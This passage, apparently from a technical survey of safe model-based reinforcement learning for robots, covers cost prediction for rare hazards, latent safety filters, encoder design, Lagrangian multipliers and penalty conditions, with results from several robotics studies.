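The predictor gives probability $p_i$ to the correct label $y_i$ of example $i$. If all the weights are 1, this loss can produce a predictor that classifies every rare unsafe state as safe. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labelled states are unsafe, and the predictor can't distinguish them from 40 of the safe ones. Its best output for these 50 states is their average, a 20% probability of being unsafe. With the usual cut-off of 50%, it classifies all 10 unsafe states as safe and is still right 99% of the time.

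*ContactGuard* (2026), which predicts, before a robot's gripper closes, whether the attempt will fail, uses the weights $w_c = N/(2N_c)$, where $N_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$. In the example above, each unsafe state gets a weight of 50 and each safe state about 0.505, so the weights in each class add up to 500. The best output for the 50 ambiguous states rises to $500/(500+20.2)$, or 96%. The predictor now catches all 10 hazards but also raises 40 false alarms, which lower its accuracy to 96%.

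The weights don't give the predictor any new information about the ambiguous states. Lowering the unweighted predictor's cut-off to 1% would flag the same 50. Weighting mainly helps during training. At the start, when every output is near 50%, safe examples supply 99% of the total gradient magnitude at an unweighted network's output, and a small network may use its capacity to fit them. But the weighted output is no longer a probability, so a planner that used the 96% as one would overestimate the risk almost fivefold.

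Plain accuracy can hide the same problem in real data. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a linear classifier trained on encoded camera images to detect overheated wax. Its accuracy was 87%, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Regression suits costs that vary in size. The simplest version minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded cost, and it has the same weakness, since its best output for the ambiguous states is again their average. Cost critics have a further difficulty because the total cost is often zero and occasionally very large. Huang and colleagues therefore compress a total cost $x$ to $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$ and train the critic to output probabilities for a fixed set of values. For example, a total of 10 becomes 2.4, and if the fixed values were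 whole numbers, the target would be a probability of 60% for 2 and 40% for 3. An episode with an unusually high cost then influences training much less than it would with a squared error.

The safety value function needs the signed margin $l$, and a pair of hinge losses can supply it. Nakamura and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\ \delta - l(z)\} + \frac{1}{N_{\text{unsafe}}}\sum_{\text{unsafe}} \max\{0,\ \delta + l(z)\}$$

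With $\delta = 0.1$, a safe state whose margin is 0.3 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.04 adds 0.06, and one at −0.2 adds 0.3. Without the positive $\delta$, a classifier that outputs zero for every state would have zero loss. The loss is averaged within each class separately, so rare failures count as much as common safe states.

However, once a safe state's margin exceeds $\delta$, the loss does not distinguish a near miss from a state far from danger, so a larger margin does not necessarily mean a safer state. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) adds a penalty that controls how steeply the margin changes at points between safe and failed latent states. This makes the boundary smoother, but distances in the latent space still may not correspond to physical distances.

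### Training on imagined states

A planner applies the cost predictor to latent states imagined by the dynamics model, but the predictor is usually trained on encoded images. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measures the effect of this mismatch on a learned cost that estimates how many frames separate two situations. This is not a safety cost, but the problem is the same. On one world model, a predictor trained on real latent states had an average error of 10.4 frames on real states and 18.0 on imagined ones, a 74% increase. On a second world model with more accurate dynamics, the increase was only 3%.

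Training on both kinds of state reduced the increase on the first model to 11%. The researchers produced the imagined examples by running the dynamics model on recorded actions, as a planner would. This method should also work for safety labels, because each recorded action sequence comes with a label of what actually happened. *ContactGuard* trains its classifier only on predicted latent states.

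Giving a cost predictor more imagined data is not always worthwhile, though. In *SafeDojo*, cost estimates were most stable when the predictor used the world model's current state and the proposed actions. Adding predicted future states improved safety only marginally and made the system less stable overall.

### Three places for the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues group existing latent safety filters by where the safety labels enter the training.

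One design adds a classifier to a world model whose parameters are frozen. *ContactGuard* does this, as does *AnySafe* by Agrawal and colleagues, which uses a failure projector. Developers can later add a new kind of hazard by training only a small network, without affecting the planner.

Joint training adds a term for predicting the labels to the world model's loss, as SafeDreamer does. The planner and the filter then share one latent state. Adding a new kind of label requires retraining the world model, which may also change the planner's behavior. Nakamura and colleagues trained their classifier jointly with the world model in simulation, but for the real robot arm they trained it after the world model was finished.

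The remaining option is to train a separate safety encoder on the labels alone and leave the world model unchanged. The planner proposes an action using its own latent state, and a classifier checks that action using the safety encoder's latent state. In Mootz and colleagues' version, the safety encoder has no dynamics model, so it can't score an imagined rollout step by step. Its classifier has to judge an action's consequences from the current images.

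### The same latent state, the same verdict

If an encoder gives a blocked corridor and a clear one the same latent state, any classifier using that state will make the same prediction about driving ahead in both, and the prediction will be wrong for one of them.

A different encoder can help only if the camera images differ between the two cases. If they do, the world model's encoder has discarded the difference, and a safety encoder that works from the images could recover it. If the images are identical, any encoder will map both cases to the same latent state.

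Real latent states contain continuous numbers, so two recordings almost never have exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues therefore divide the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 groups. Each combination of a cluster and a group is a cell, and situations in the same cell count as indistinguishable. An action that leads to a collision is called a hazard. If cell $j$ contains $u_j$ hazards and $n_j$ safe actions, the overlap is

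$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,u_j \ge 1} n_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

The overlap is the share of safe actions that have at least one hazard in their cell. For example, suppose three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe actions and 0, 1 and 9 hazards, respectively. The overlap is 40%, and the single hazard in the second cell accounts for three quarters of it.

Mootz and colleagues prove that if a filter must accept or refuse each cell as a whole, the overlap is the lowest share of safe actions it can refuse while still refusing every recorded hazard. The filter has to refuse each cell that contains a hazard, along with all the safe actions there, but it doesn't need to refuse any other cells.

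The overlap depends on how fine the cells are, and it would be zero for any encoder if every recorded action had its own cell. It also doesn't limit a trained classifier's accuracy, because the classifier can label actions in the same cell differently. The overlap can be used to compare encoders at the same resolution.

### A maze with a movable block

In the experiment, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze in a simulator. A block stands in one of seven places, chosen at random for each episode. The block appears in the 64 by 64 pixel camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. An action consists of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17%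 of the actions were hazards.

All three designs started from the same type of world model. For joint training, Mootz and colleagues added the cross-entropy of the safety label to the world model's loss with a weight of 1. They then trained the same small classifier on each type of latent state. They set each filter's threshold on held-out examples so that it accepted about 2% of the hazards. Because the miss rates match, readers can compare the designs by how many safe actions they refuse.

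| | Frozen world model | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filter with the separate encoder rejected about half as many safe actions as the other two. The planner reached as many goals with this filter as with none. Without a filter, 37% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. This filter reduced those shares to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall collisions, but they often stopped the ball before it reached the goal or touched anything.

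A good overall miss rate can hide a dangerously high miss rate for one kind of hazard. Hazards caused by the block are a small minority, so a filter can miss 15% of them and still miss only 2% of all hazards. This is another case of the rare-hazard problem, but the rare examples here are one kind of hazard within the unsafe class, so weights that only balance safe against unsafe examples would not correct it.

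To test whether the encoders retained information about the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes. The ball and the action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block's position differed, so that the action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the frozen world model rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in 116. The jointly trained filter classified both scenes correctly in 10% of the pairs, and the separate encoder's filter did so in 86%.

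Distances between latent states explain these results. In the frozen world model, the distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.001% of the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. Joint training raised this to about 1%, and the separate encoder raised it to 88%. The labels did change the jointly trained encoder, but far too little to separate the paired scenes adequately.

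### How far the result reaches

The experiment used one environment and one world model. The thresholds also came from random actions rather than actions the planner chose, so the 2% miss rate may not hold for the planner's proposals.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of separate training, because the safety encoder had a different architecture and learned from an additional signal, how long the ball would take to brake. Mootz and colleagues trained the safety encoder three times but the other two designs only once each, and they report joint training with only one weight on the label. A larger weight might have preserved more of the block, but perhaps made the planner perform worse.

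The number of refusals also depends on more than how much information a latent state contains. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same classifier the true position of everything in the maze, it refused 25.9% of the safe actions, more than with the safety encoder. With only the ball's position and speed, it refused 55.6%. With the frozen world model, it refused 30.2%, although that model contained practically no more information about the block. The safety encoder's advantage therefore probably comes partly from arranging the information in a form that a small classifier can use easily. This helps in practice, but a better classifier might narrow the gap.

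The results for the block are harder to explain away, since a classifier can't recover what the encoder has dropped. But the maze world model was trained only to predict its next latent state and infer which actions had moved the ball. It didn't have to reconstruct images, so it could easily drop an obstacle that seldom affected the ball's movement. The image term in SafeDreamer's loss further encourages the encoder to keep a visible block. Huang and colleagues found that this term and the size of the latent state had a large effect on how far their agent could reduce its costs. The maze result is therefore strong evidence against adding a lightly weighted label to a world model that doesn't reconstruct images, but much weaker evidence about models that do.

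### The case for joint training

The general argument for joint training is that a latent state should suit the predictions made from it. *JEDI* (2026) tested this on five Atari games, measuring reward but not safety. Agents whose latent states were trained together with the dynamics earned more reward than agents whose encoder was trained separately to compress images.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* includes a safety task in which a robot arm had to lift a pan off a hotplate before the wax overheated. The researchers trained a world model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct infrared images as well. The infrared images served as a detailed safety label because they showed the wax's temperature. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it had no infrared camera when it ran. The filter trained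 on ordinary images alone usually left the pan on the hotplate.

But the extra training target may not have improved the encoder. A test of how much information the encoded images contained about overheating gave about the same low score with and without the target. The filter also intervened earlier than one with an infrared camera, and at more variable temperatures. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but not how to tell exactly how hot the wax was. The researchers say they can't separate the target's effect on the latent states from its effect on the dynamics. If the benefit came from the dynamics, a separate safety encoder without a dynamics model could not provide it.

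Other results are compatible with joint training but don't test it. Removing the safety head from *SafeDojo* reduced the share of episodes that succeeded safely from 48% to 38% on one task. This shows that estimating the cost helped, but not that the estimate had to be trained with the world model. In Nakamura and colleagues' car simulation, a jointly trained filter classified states almost as well as one that knew the car's exact position, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.984 and 0.987 respectively. But the obstacle in that task never moved, unlike the block whose movement made the maze difficult, so the latent state only had to contain the car's position and heading.

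Changing the training data instead of the loss can also get an encoder to represent failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains its encoder and dynamics model together on successful and failed attempts by robots. Some failures come from a simulator with noisy controls and misplaced objects, and these teach the model about coarse mistakes such as knocking something over. Others come from half-trained versions of the robot's policy, which fail in subtler ways, such as letting go slightly too early. A model trained only on successes tends to predict that a bad grasp will succeed, and a cost predictor applied to that prediction would miss the failure.

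Mootz and colleagues trained the same predictor both jointly and separately on the same task, but none of these studies did, so the choice between the designs remains open. In the meantime, a team can easily check its encoder with scene pairs like those Mootz and colleagues used. It can photograph a table with and without a spill, encode both images, and see whether their latent states are much closer together than those of unrelated scenes. If the two states are nearly identical, a better classifier won't help, and the team needs a different encoder or a different loss.

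### Weighting dynamics errors by their importance for safety

Safety requirements can also change how the dynamics model itself is trained. An ordinary loss treats an error in the height of a drone like an equally large error in any other variable, even if the drone is flying just below a ceiling. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, give each state variable $j$ a weight $w_j$:

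$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_j w_j\big(\hat s'_{n,j} - s'_{n,j}\big)^2, \qquad w_j = \prod_i \left(\frac{|\partial \bar h_i/\partial s_j|}{|b_i|} + 1\right)$$

Here $\hat s'_{n,j}$ and $s'_{n,j}$ are the predicted and recorded next values of variable $j$ in example $n$. The product runs over the safety constraints, each written as $\bar h_i(s) + b_i \le 0$. A variable gets a high weight if it strongly affects a constraint whose limit $b_i$ is small, because even a small error in that variable can be enough to cross the limit.

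In their version of Cart-Pole, the pole may lean at most 0.2 radians to either side, and the cart may move at most 2.4 metres either way. Writing these as four one-sided limits gives the pole's angle a weight of $(1/0.2+1)^2 = 36$ and the cart's position a weight of about 2. The two speeds have a weight of 1 because no constraint applies to them.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the formula. It gives no extra weight to the pole's rotation speed, even though an error in that speed becomes an error in the pole's angle one step later. For simple limits like these, the weight is also the same whether the pole is upright or about to exceed its limit. Ma and colleagues call the method a heuristic and expect it to increase the overall prediction error and possibly reduce the reward, which they accept in exchange for more safety.

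Ma and colleagues compared weighted and equal losses on a simulated quadrotor and on a robot car that drives to a goal. They measured the guaranteed minimum probability that the policy stays safe for a given number of steps. The weighted loss gave better guarantees in both tasks while performance remained good. They present these results as curves and do not give the size of the improvement.

A second comparison in the same paper is also relevant to joint training. The system uses a separate network to learn how large the dynamics model's errors may be. When the loss that kept these error estimates wide enough also adjusted the dynamics model, the results were worse than when the dynamics model learned only from its own prediction errors.

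The formula requires state variables with a known meaning, such as an angle or a height, and Ma and colleagues assume that the agent can observe all of them. The numbers in a latent state have no such meaning. A designer could calculate the weights from a learned margin $l(z)$ instead, but errors in the classifier would then also affect the dynamics model. If the classifier had not learned a hazard, the weights would not emphasize that hazard when the dynamics model was trained.

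## Planning and control with predicted costs

With a trained dynamics model and cost predictor, an agent can estimate the reward and cost of any course of action. It still needs a rule for choosing a course of action based on these estimates. Suppose a delivery robot simulates three routes through a workshop and has a cost budget of 0.5 per trip.

| Route | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Reward − 1 × cost | Reward − 2 × cost | Reward − 20 × cost |
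|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 | −30 |
| Moderate | 7 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | −1 |
| Slow | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The moderate route earns the most reward within the budget. If the designer multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the reward, the robot finds this route only when the weight is between about 1.9 and 10. With a weight of 1 it takes the fast route, and with 20 the slow one. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the training algorithm raises while the cost exceeds the budget and lowers otherwise. Constrained planning rules out the fast route because it exceeds the budget, then picks the moderate route because it earns more than the slow one. A safety filter leaves the choice of route to the robot's policy and replaces only individual actions that would lead to danger.

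### A fixed penalty

The simplest rule scores each step by $r - \lambda\hat{c}$, where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost and the designer fixes the weight $\lambda$. Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), the method by Thomas and colleagues, uses a penalty of this kind. The condition on its penalty $C$ comes from comparing two returns. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step for up to $H^*$ steps, and then pays $C$ at every step. After a safe action, it can earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. Multiplying both discounted returns by $1-\gamma$ shows that the safe action scores higher if

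$$r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,(r_{\max} + C) \;<\; r_{\min}$$

Solving this for $C$ gives the condition from the discussion of budgets, $C > (r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\gamma^{H^*} - r_{\max}$.

With a smaller penalty, a violation can earn the agent more than safe behaviour. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, the agent can collect up to 9.56 on its way to the violation. A penalty of $C = 0.05$ subtracts 4.52, leaving 5.04. If the agent is stuck behind a closed gate, where safe behaviour earns nothing, it does better by crashing through. At $C = 0.11$ the penalty subtracts 9.95, which makes the total negative, so the agent does better by staying behind the gate.

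The required penalty rises steeply with the delay before the violation, from about 1.7 for $H^* = 100$ to 151 for $H^* = 500$, because discounting shrinks a late penalty. Negative rewards also raise it, because an agent that receives negative reward at every step has a reason to crash if crashing ends its losses. For rewards between −1 and 0 and $H^* = 10$, the penalty has to exceed 1.1.

SMBPO recomputes the penalty $C$ during training from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far. After each real episode, it refits an ensemble of dynamics models and simulates 10-step rollouts from recorded states, with a randomly chosen model predicting each step. It then trains the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated steps. An engineer supplies the function that identifies unsafe states. If a learned cost predictor replaced this function, any hazard it missed would incur no penalty,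 however large $C$ was.

Thomas and colleagues also prove a safety result for imperfect models. Suppose the model outputs a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent plans for the worst state in the set. If some action has an estimated value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the agent's preferred action is safe. Their program averages over the models instead of taking the worst case, so it doesn't meet these conditions. They found that averaging worked better, probably because the worst case was too cautious and limited exploration.

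The experiments tested SMBPO on four simulated walking and running robots, where a violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. SMBPO's returns were similar to or higher than those of the model-free safe methods, with far fewer violations. Larger hand-set values of $C$ reduced the number of violations but slowed learning.

The calculation assumes deterministic dynamics. The paper's appendix extends it to random dynamics, but the extension doesn't yield a usable penalty. An action counts as safe if the agent can keep the probability of an eventual violation below $p$. After an unsafe action, the probability of a violation within $H$ steps is at least $q$. The condition on the penalty $C$ divides by $q\gamma^H - p$, but Thomas and colleagues note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so this divisor is negative. For rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty satisfies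 the underlying inequality. A safe action can be almost as risky as an unsafe one, in which case a larger penalty lowers the scores of both.

### A multiplier that follows the budget

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a search for a policy and a weight at the same time:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\}$$

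$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's expected reward and cost, $d$ is the budget, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$.

In the workshop, let $\lambda$ start at 0 with $\alpha = 0.1$. The robot takes the fast route, whose cost exceeds the budget by 1.5, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 per trip. After 13 trips it reaches 1.95, and the robot switches to the moderate route. That route costs 0.1 less than the budget, so $\lambda$ now falls by 0.01 per trip until the robot prefers the fast route again. In the long run, the robot takes the fast route on one trip in 16 and its average cost is exactly the budget of 0.5, although each fast trip costs four times that much.

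### Feasible plans first

SafeDreamer, whose world model includes a cost predictor, can apply the constraint each time it plans. At every step, the planner by Huang and colleagues does the following:

1. It samples many sequences of $H$ actions, some from a normal distribution and some from a policy trained only for reward.
2. It imagines each sequence in the world model and estimates its reward $\hat{J}_R$ and its cost $\hat{J}_C$.
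3. It counts the sequences with $\hat{J}_C$ below the budget. If there are too few, it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first. Otherwise it discards the others and ranks the affordable ones by reward.
4. It fits the mean and standard deviation of the normal distribution to the best sequences and returns to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, it samples a sequence from the final distribution and carries out the first action.

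This is a constrained version of the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeatedly sampling around its best candidates. The cost estimate in step 3 scales up the imagined cost to a whole episode of $L$ steps:

$$\hat{J}_C = \frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat{c}_t$$

Huang and colleagues use this estimate to avoid errors in the cost critic. The estimate treats the next few steps as typical of the whole episode. With a budget of 2 for 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan is allowed a predicted cost of only about 0.03, so the robot can't save its budget for one risky passage it must cross. The estimate also leaves out the cost of hitting a wall just beyond the horizon.

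A second version partly corrects this. Once enough sequences are within the cost limit, it ranks them by $\hat{J}_R - \lambda \hat{J}_C$, where $\hat{J}_C$ now includes the cost critic's prediction beyond the horizon. The multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the cost of real episodes. Planning at every step is slow, so a third version trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts with a Lagrangian penalty and acts without planning.

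The planner always returns an action, even if the predicted cost of every sequence exceeds the budget. It also doesn't check the sequence it finally samples. If half of the best plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average leads straight into it. Further rounds of sampling usually settle on one side, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They report nearly zero cost on various tasks, with either low-dimensional or image-only input, and better results than competing model-based and model-free methods. This matters because model-free Lagrangian methods often exceed a near-zero cost budget, or meet it without completing the task. A cost near zero still allows occasional violations.

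### Robot policies that follow instructions

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a multiplier to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. For each instruction and starting image, the policy generates 16 action sequences, and a video world model predicts their outcomes in chunks of eight control steps. A classifier scores the predicted frames for success, and a safety head predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost $c_i$ of sequence $i$ is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.

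The program standardises the rewards and costs within the group by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives each sequence a reward advantage $A^r_i$ and a cost advantage $A^c_i$. Training makes sequences with a high combined advantage more likely:

$$A_i = A^r_i - \eta A^c_i, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \eta + 0.05\,(\bar{c} - 0.2)\}$$

Here $\eta$ is the multiplier and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average cost. The budget of 0.2 limits the predicted contact probability in the riskiest moments, not the number of collisions. At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. The researchers caution that this result doesn't show that the robot meets a cost limit in deployment.

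On SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm works around obstacles, the trained *SafeDojo* policy completed its task without a collision in 53% of episodes and with a collision in another 11%. The best competing method completed the task without a collision in 45% of episodes, and the same policy before reinforcement learning did so in 39%. When the obstacles were farther from the target but still in the arm's path, a layout absent from training, the advantage almost disappeared (49.6% against 49.5%). On real robot arms, the average was 70% over five tasks, though with few trials.

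The multiplier has little time to adapt, because training consists of only 20 to 100 policy updates. If the average cost is 0.3, each update raises $\eta$ by 0.005, so even 100 updates add only 0.5. The starting value therefore matters a great deal. On one task, the share of safe successes was 38% when $\eta$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The designer still had to tune a weight by hand, which multipliers are meant to make unnecessary. When $\eta$ started at 0.3 on the same task, keeping it fixed made hardly any difference to safe successes (46% against 48%).

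### Several agents, one price

A slow multiplier and a poor cost predictor can both cause an agent to exceed its budget. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) try to separate these two explanations in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents in a shared world model. The model predicts a cost for each agent, and the team's cost is the average of these predictions. The agents train on 14-step imagined rollouts, with one multiplier $\beta$ for the whole team.

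The multiplier is updated using the cost of real episodes. If it were updated using imagined cost, the model's errors would affect it, and the model underestimated cost in 17 of the 18 runs in which the researchers measured the difference. In the two main settings, imagined cost was about a third lower than real cost, so a multiplier based on imagined cost would stop rising at an imagined cost of 10, when the real cost was about 15.

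A designer could instead leave a safety margin for the model's errors. For costs between 0 and 1, Shmueli and Shperberg derive a margin of 13.1 times the cost predictor's average error per step plus 83.2 times the dynamics model's average error, so dynamics error counts about six times as much. But they couldn't estimate the dynamics error from the training data well enough for the margin to be useful, so they rely on measured cost.

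In one test, eight soldiers fight eight enemies in the video game StarCraft. The cost is the number of soldiers lost, plus the number of surviving soldiers if any enemies remain at the end. The cost budget is zero. The researchers trained agents with several rules for the multiplier, each for 100,000 steps.

| Multiplier | Final value | Cost per battle | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
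| Follows imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Follows measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

CA-MAMBA standardises advantages as *SafeDojo* does, so a multiplier of 1 gives cost and reward equal weight. With that multiplier, agents using the model's cost estimates incurred two thirds less cost than agents that ignored cost. With a multiplier of 5, the agents avoided combat and never won. They incurred the maximum cost, because surviving soldiers count against the team when the enemies survive too.

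The learned multiplier rose slowly. Each battle raised it by $4 \times 10^{-5}$ times the excess cost. Even if every battle had cost the maximum of 8, the multiplier would have needed about 3,100 battles to get from 0 to 1, and the whole training run had roughly 3,000.

The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with two agents sharing control of its joints. The runner incurred cost while it exceeded a speed limit, and the cost budget was 5 per episode. With the learned multiplier, the average cost was 18.2. In two sets of three runs with the multiplier fixed at 1, the averages were 0.6 and 2.4, and all six runs met the budget with about the same reward. Starting the learned multiplier at 1 instead of near 0 reduced the average to 4.0, although one of the three runs still exceeded the budget.

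Shmueli and Shperberg conclude that the model's cost estimates could support tighter budgets than the learned multiplier achieves. This can hold even if the estimates are a third too low. If the model underestimates every cost by the same factor, standardisation removes the error, and the agents still learn which actions cost more. The HalfCheetah results are good evidence for the conclusion, because only the multiplier changed. The StarCraft evidence is weaker, because the costs of 1.75 and 2.05 differ by less than the variation between runs, and no rule brought the cost close to zero.

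The tests cover one task per benchmark, and fixing the multiplier at 1 is not a general solution. With a looser HalfCheetah budget of 25, which the learned multiplier already met, fixing it at 1 reduced the reward by 10% to 25% through unnecessary caution. A multiplier also can't compensate for a hazard that the cost predictor doesn't recognise. In one constructed example, the multiplier grows forever while the agents stay unsafe, because the predicted costs don't show which action to avoid.

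CA-MAMBA's clearest advantage is needing less real experience. In 23 of 24 combinations of StarCraft map and budget, it had a lower cost after 100,000 steps than two methods without a world model. The better of the two typically needed 10 to 20 times as many steps to match both its cost and its win rate. But learning was not necessarily safer, since with a four-legged robot controlled by two agents, CA-MAMBA accumulated more cost above the limit in its first million steps than one of the other methods did.

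### A filter trained in imagination

Penalties, multipliers and constrained planning all weigh safety while choosing how to do the task. A safety filter works separately, so one filter can check a trained policy, a planner or a person with a remote control. The latent safety filter by Nakamura and colleagues needs three trained parts: a world model, a failure classifier that supplies the margin $l(z)$, and a safety value function $V(z)$ with its backup policy. The first two learn from recordings. The value function and backup policy then learn entirely inside the world model, whose parameters stay fixed:

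1. The program encodes a random recorded observation. Starting from an arbitrary latent state could place the agent in a situation that corresponds to no real image.
2. It imagines a short rollout from there. In the car experiment the limit is 25 steps, so that the rollout doesn't drift too far from the recorded data.
3. The classifier calculates the margin at each imagined state.
4. The program moves $V$ towards the value given by the discounted safety Bellman equation, and trains the backup policy to choose the actions with the highest $V$.

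Nobody has to demonstrate a recovery, because the backup policy discovers recoveries by trial and error in imagination. When the robot runs, the filter applies a switching rule to each action $a_t$ that the task policy or operator proposes:

$$a^{\text{exec}}_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } V(\hat{z}_{t+1}) > \epsilon \\ \pi^{\text{backup}}(z_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The world model predicts only the next latent state $\hat{z}_{t+1}$, which is enough because $V$ already estimates the worst future margin. In theory $\epsilon$ can be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to allow for numerical errors and delays.

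The rule intervenes only when the robot is close to danger, and then steers it away as strongly as possible. A gentler filter could search for the safe action nearest to the proposed one. Nakamura and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Comparison with an exact solution

Nakamura and colleagues first used a problem they could solve exactly to find out how much accuracy the filter loses by working from images. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can only go straight or turn left or right. It has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The car's state is just two coordinates and a heading, so a standard program can calculate the true safety value on a grid.

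The researchers compared the latent filter with one that used the same learning algorithm but was given the car's exact state and the true obstacle. The two were almost equally accurate overall. The latent filter classified about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe, against 5% for the filter with exact information, and 2.7% of safe states as unsafe, against 1%. From 250 starting positions where escape was possible, the latent filter's backup policy avoided the obstacle 240 times and the other filter's policy 246 times.

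A gap in the data made the filter too cautious. When the world model was trained only on recordings in which the car went straight or turned left, the filter marked states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. This error is relatively harmless because the missing data concerned a way to escape, but a lack of data about a danger could make the filter not cautious enough.

### Comparison with a cost critic

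The second test was the simulated task in which a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The task policy was trained with DreamerV3, already with a penalty for knocking over a block. Nakamura and colleagues built a comparison filter on SQRL, a CMDP-based method. This filter used the same world model and failure classifier but learned a cost critic instead of a safety value function. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation under a policy trained to minimise that probability, and the filter intervenes when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Each method attempted the task from 50 starting positions.

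| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Cost critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Cost critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The arm toppled a block in 10 attempts with the latent filter and in 11 with the stricter cost critic, so the two methods were about equally safe. However, the arm completed every attempt with the latent filter. Lowering the critic's threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 prevented only three accidents and stopped the arm from completing most attempts.

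Nakamura and colleagues conclude that their filter is less sensitive to its settings, but they report only one threshold for the latent filter in this test, so the table doesn't show how it would respond to a similar change. They also compare it with another filter, not with a policy trained under a cost budget. Even the best result in the table has accidents in one out of five attempts.

### The open bag

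For the hardware test, a robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag without spilling any Skittles, and 150 in which it spilled some. The researchers labelled the spills by hand. The world model, filter and controls all ran 15 times a second.

A person steering the arm could lift the bag by its open end without the filter intervening. When the person gripped the closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and kept the sweets inside. When the person swung the bag from side to side by its closed end, the filter slowed the arm but still allowed the movement, which a simple ban on gripping the closed end would have prevented.

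Next, the researchers trained a policy to make dangerous movements by having it imitate 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, the reported 63.6% fall in failures. Three of those spills were a single sweet, and the fourth was 24% of the contents.

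A difference this large would be unlikely by chance, but with only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a failure rate based on 4 spills is about 8% to 55%. The runs also include only successful grasps. Another policy, trained on careful demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't make a good policy worse.

The researchers then replayed one dangerous recorded movement with different bags. The filter prevented a spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two of three kinds of M&Ms, whose bags were stiffer and whose contents moved differently. With one of these, the filter intervened before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but that the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves.

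### Must a filter cost performance?

A common objection to filters is that overriding an agent's actions disturbs its learning and keeps it from the best behaviour. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a good enough filter has no such effect in the long run. They treat the filter as part of the environment. If the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the filter passes on an action $\phi(s,a)$, and the environment responds to that:

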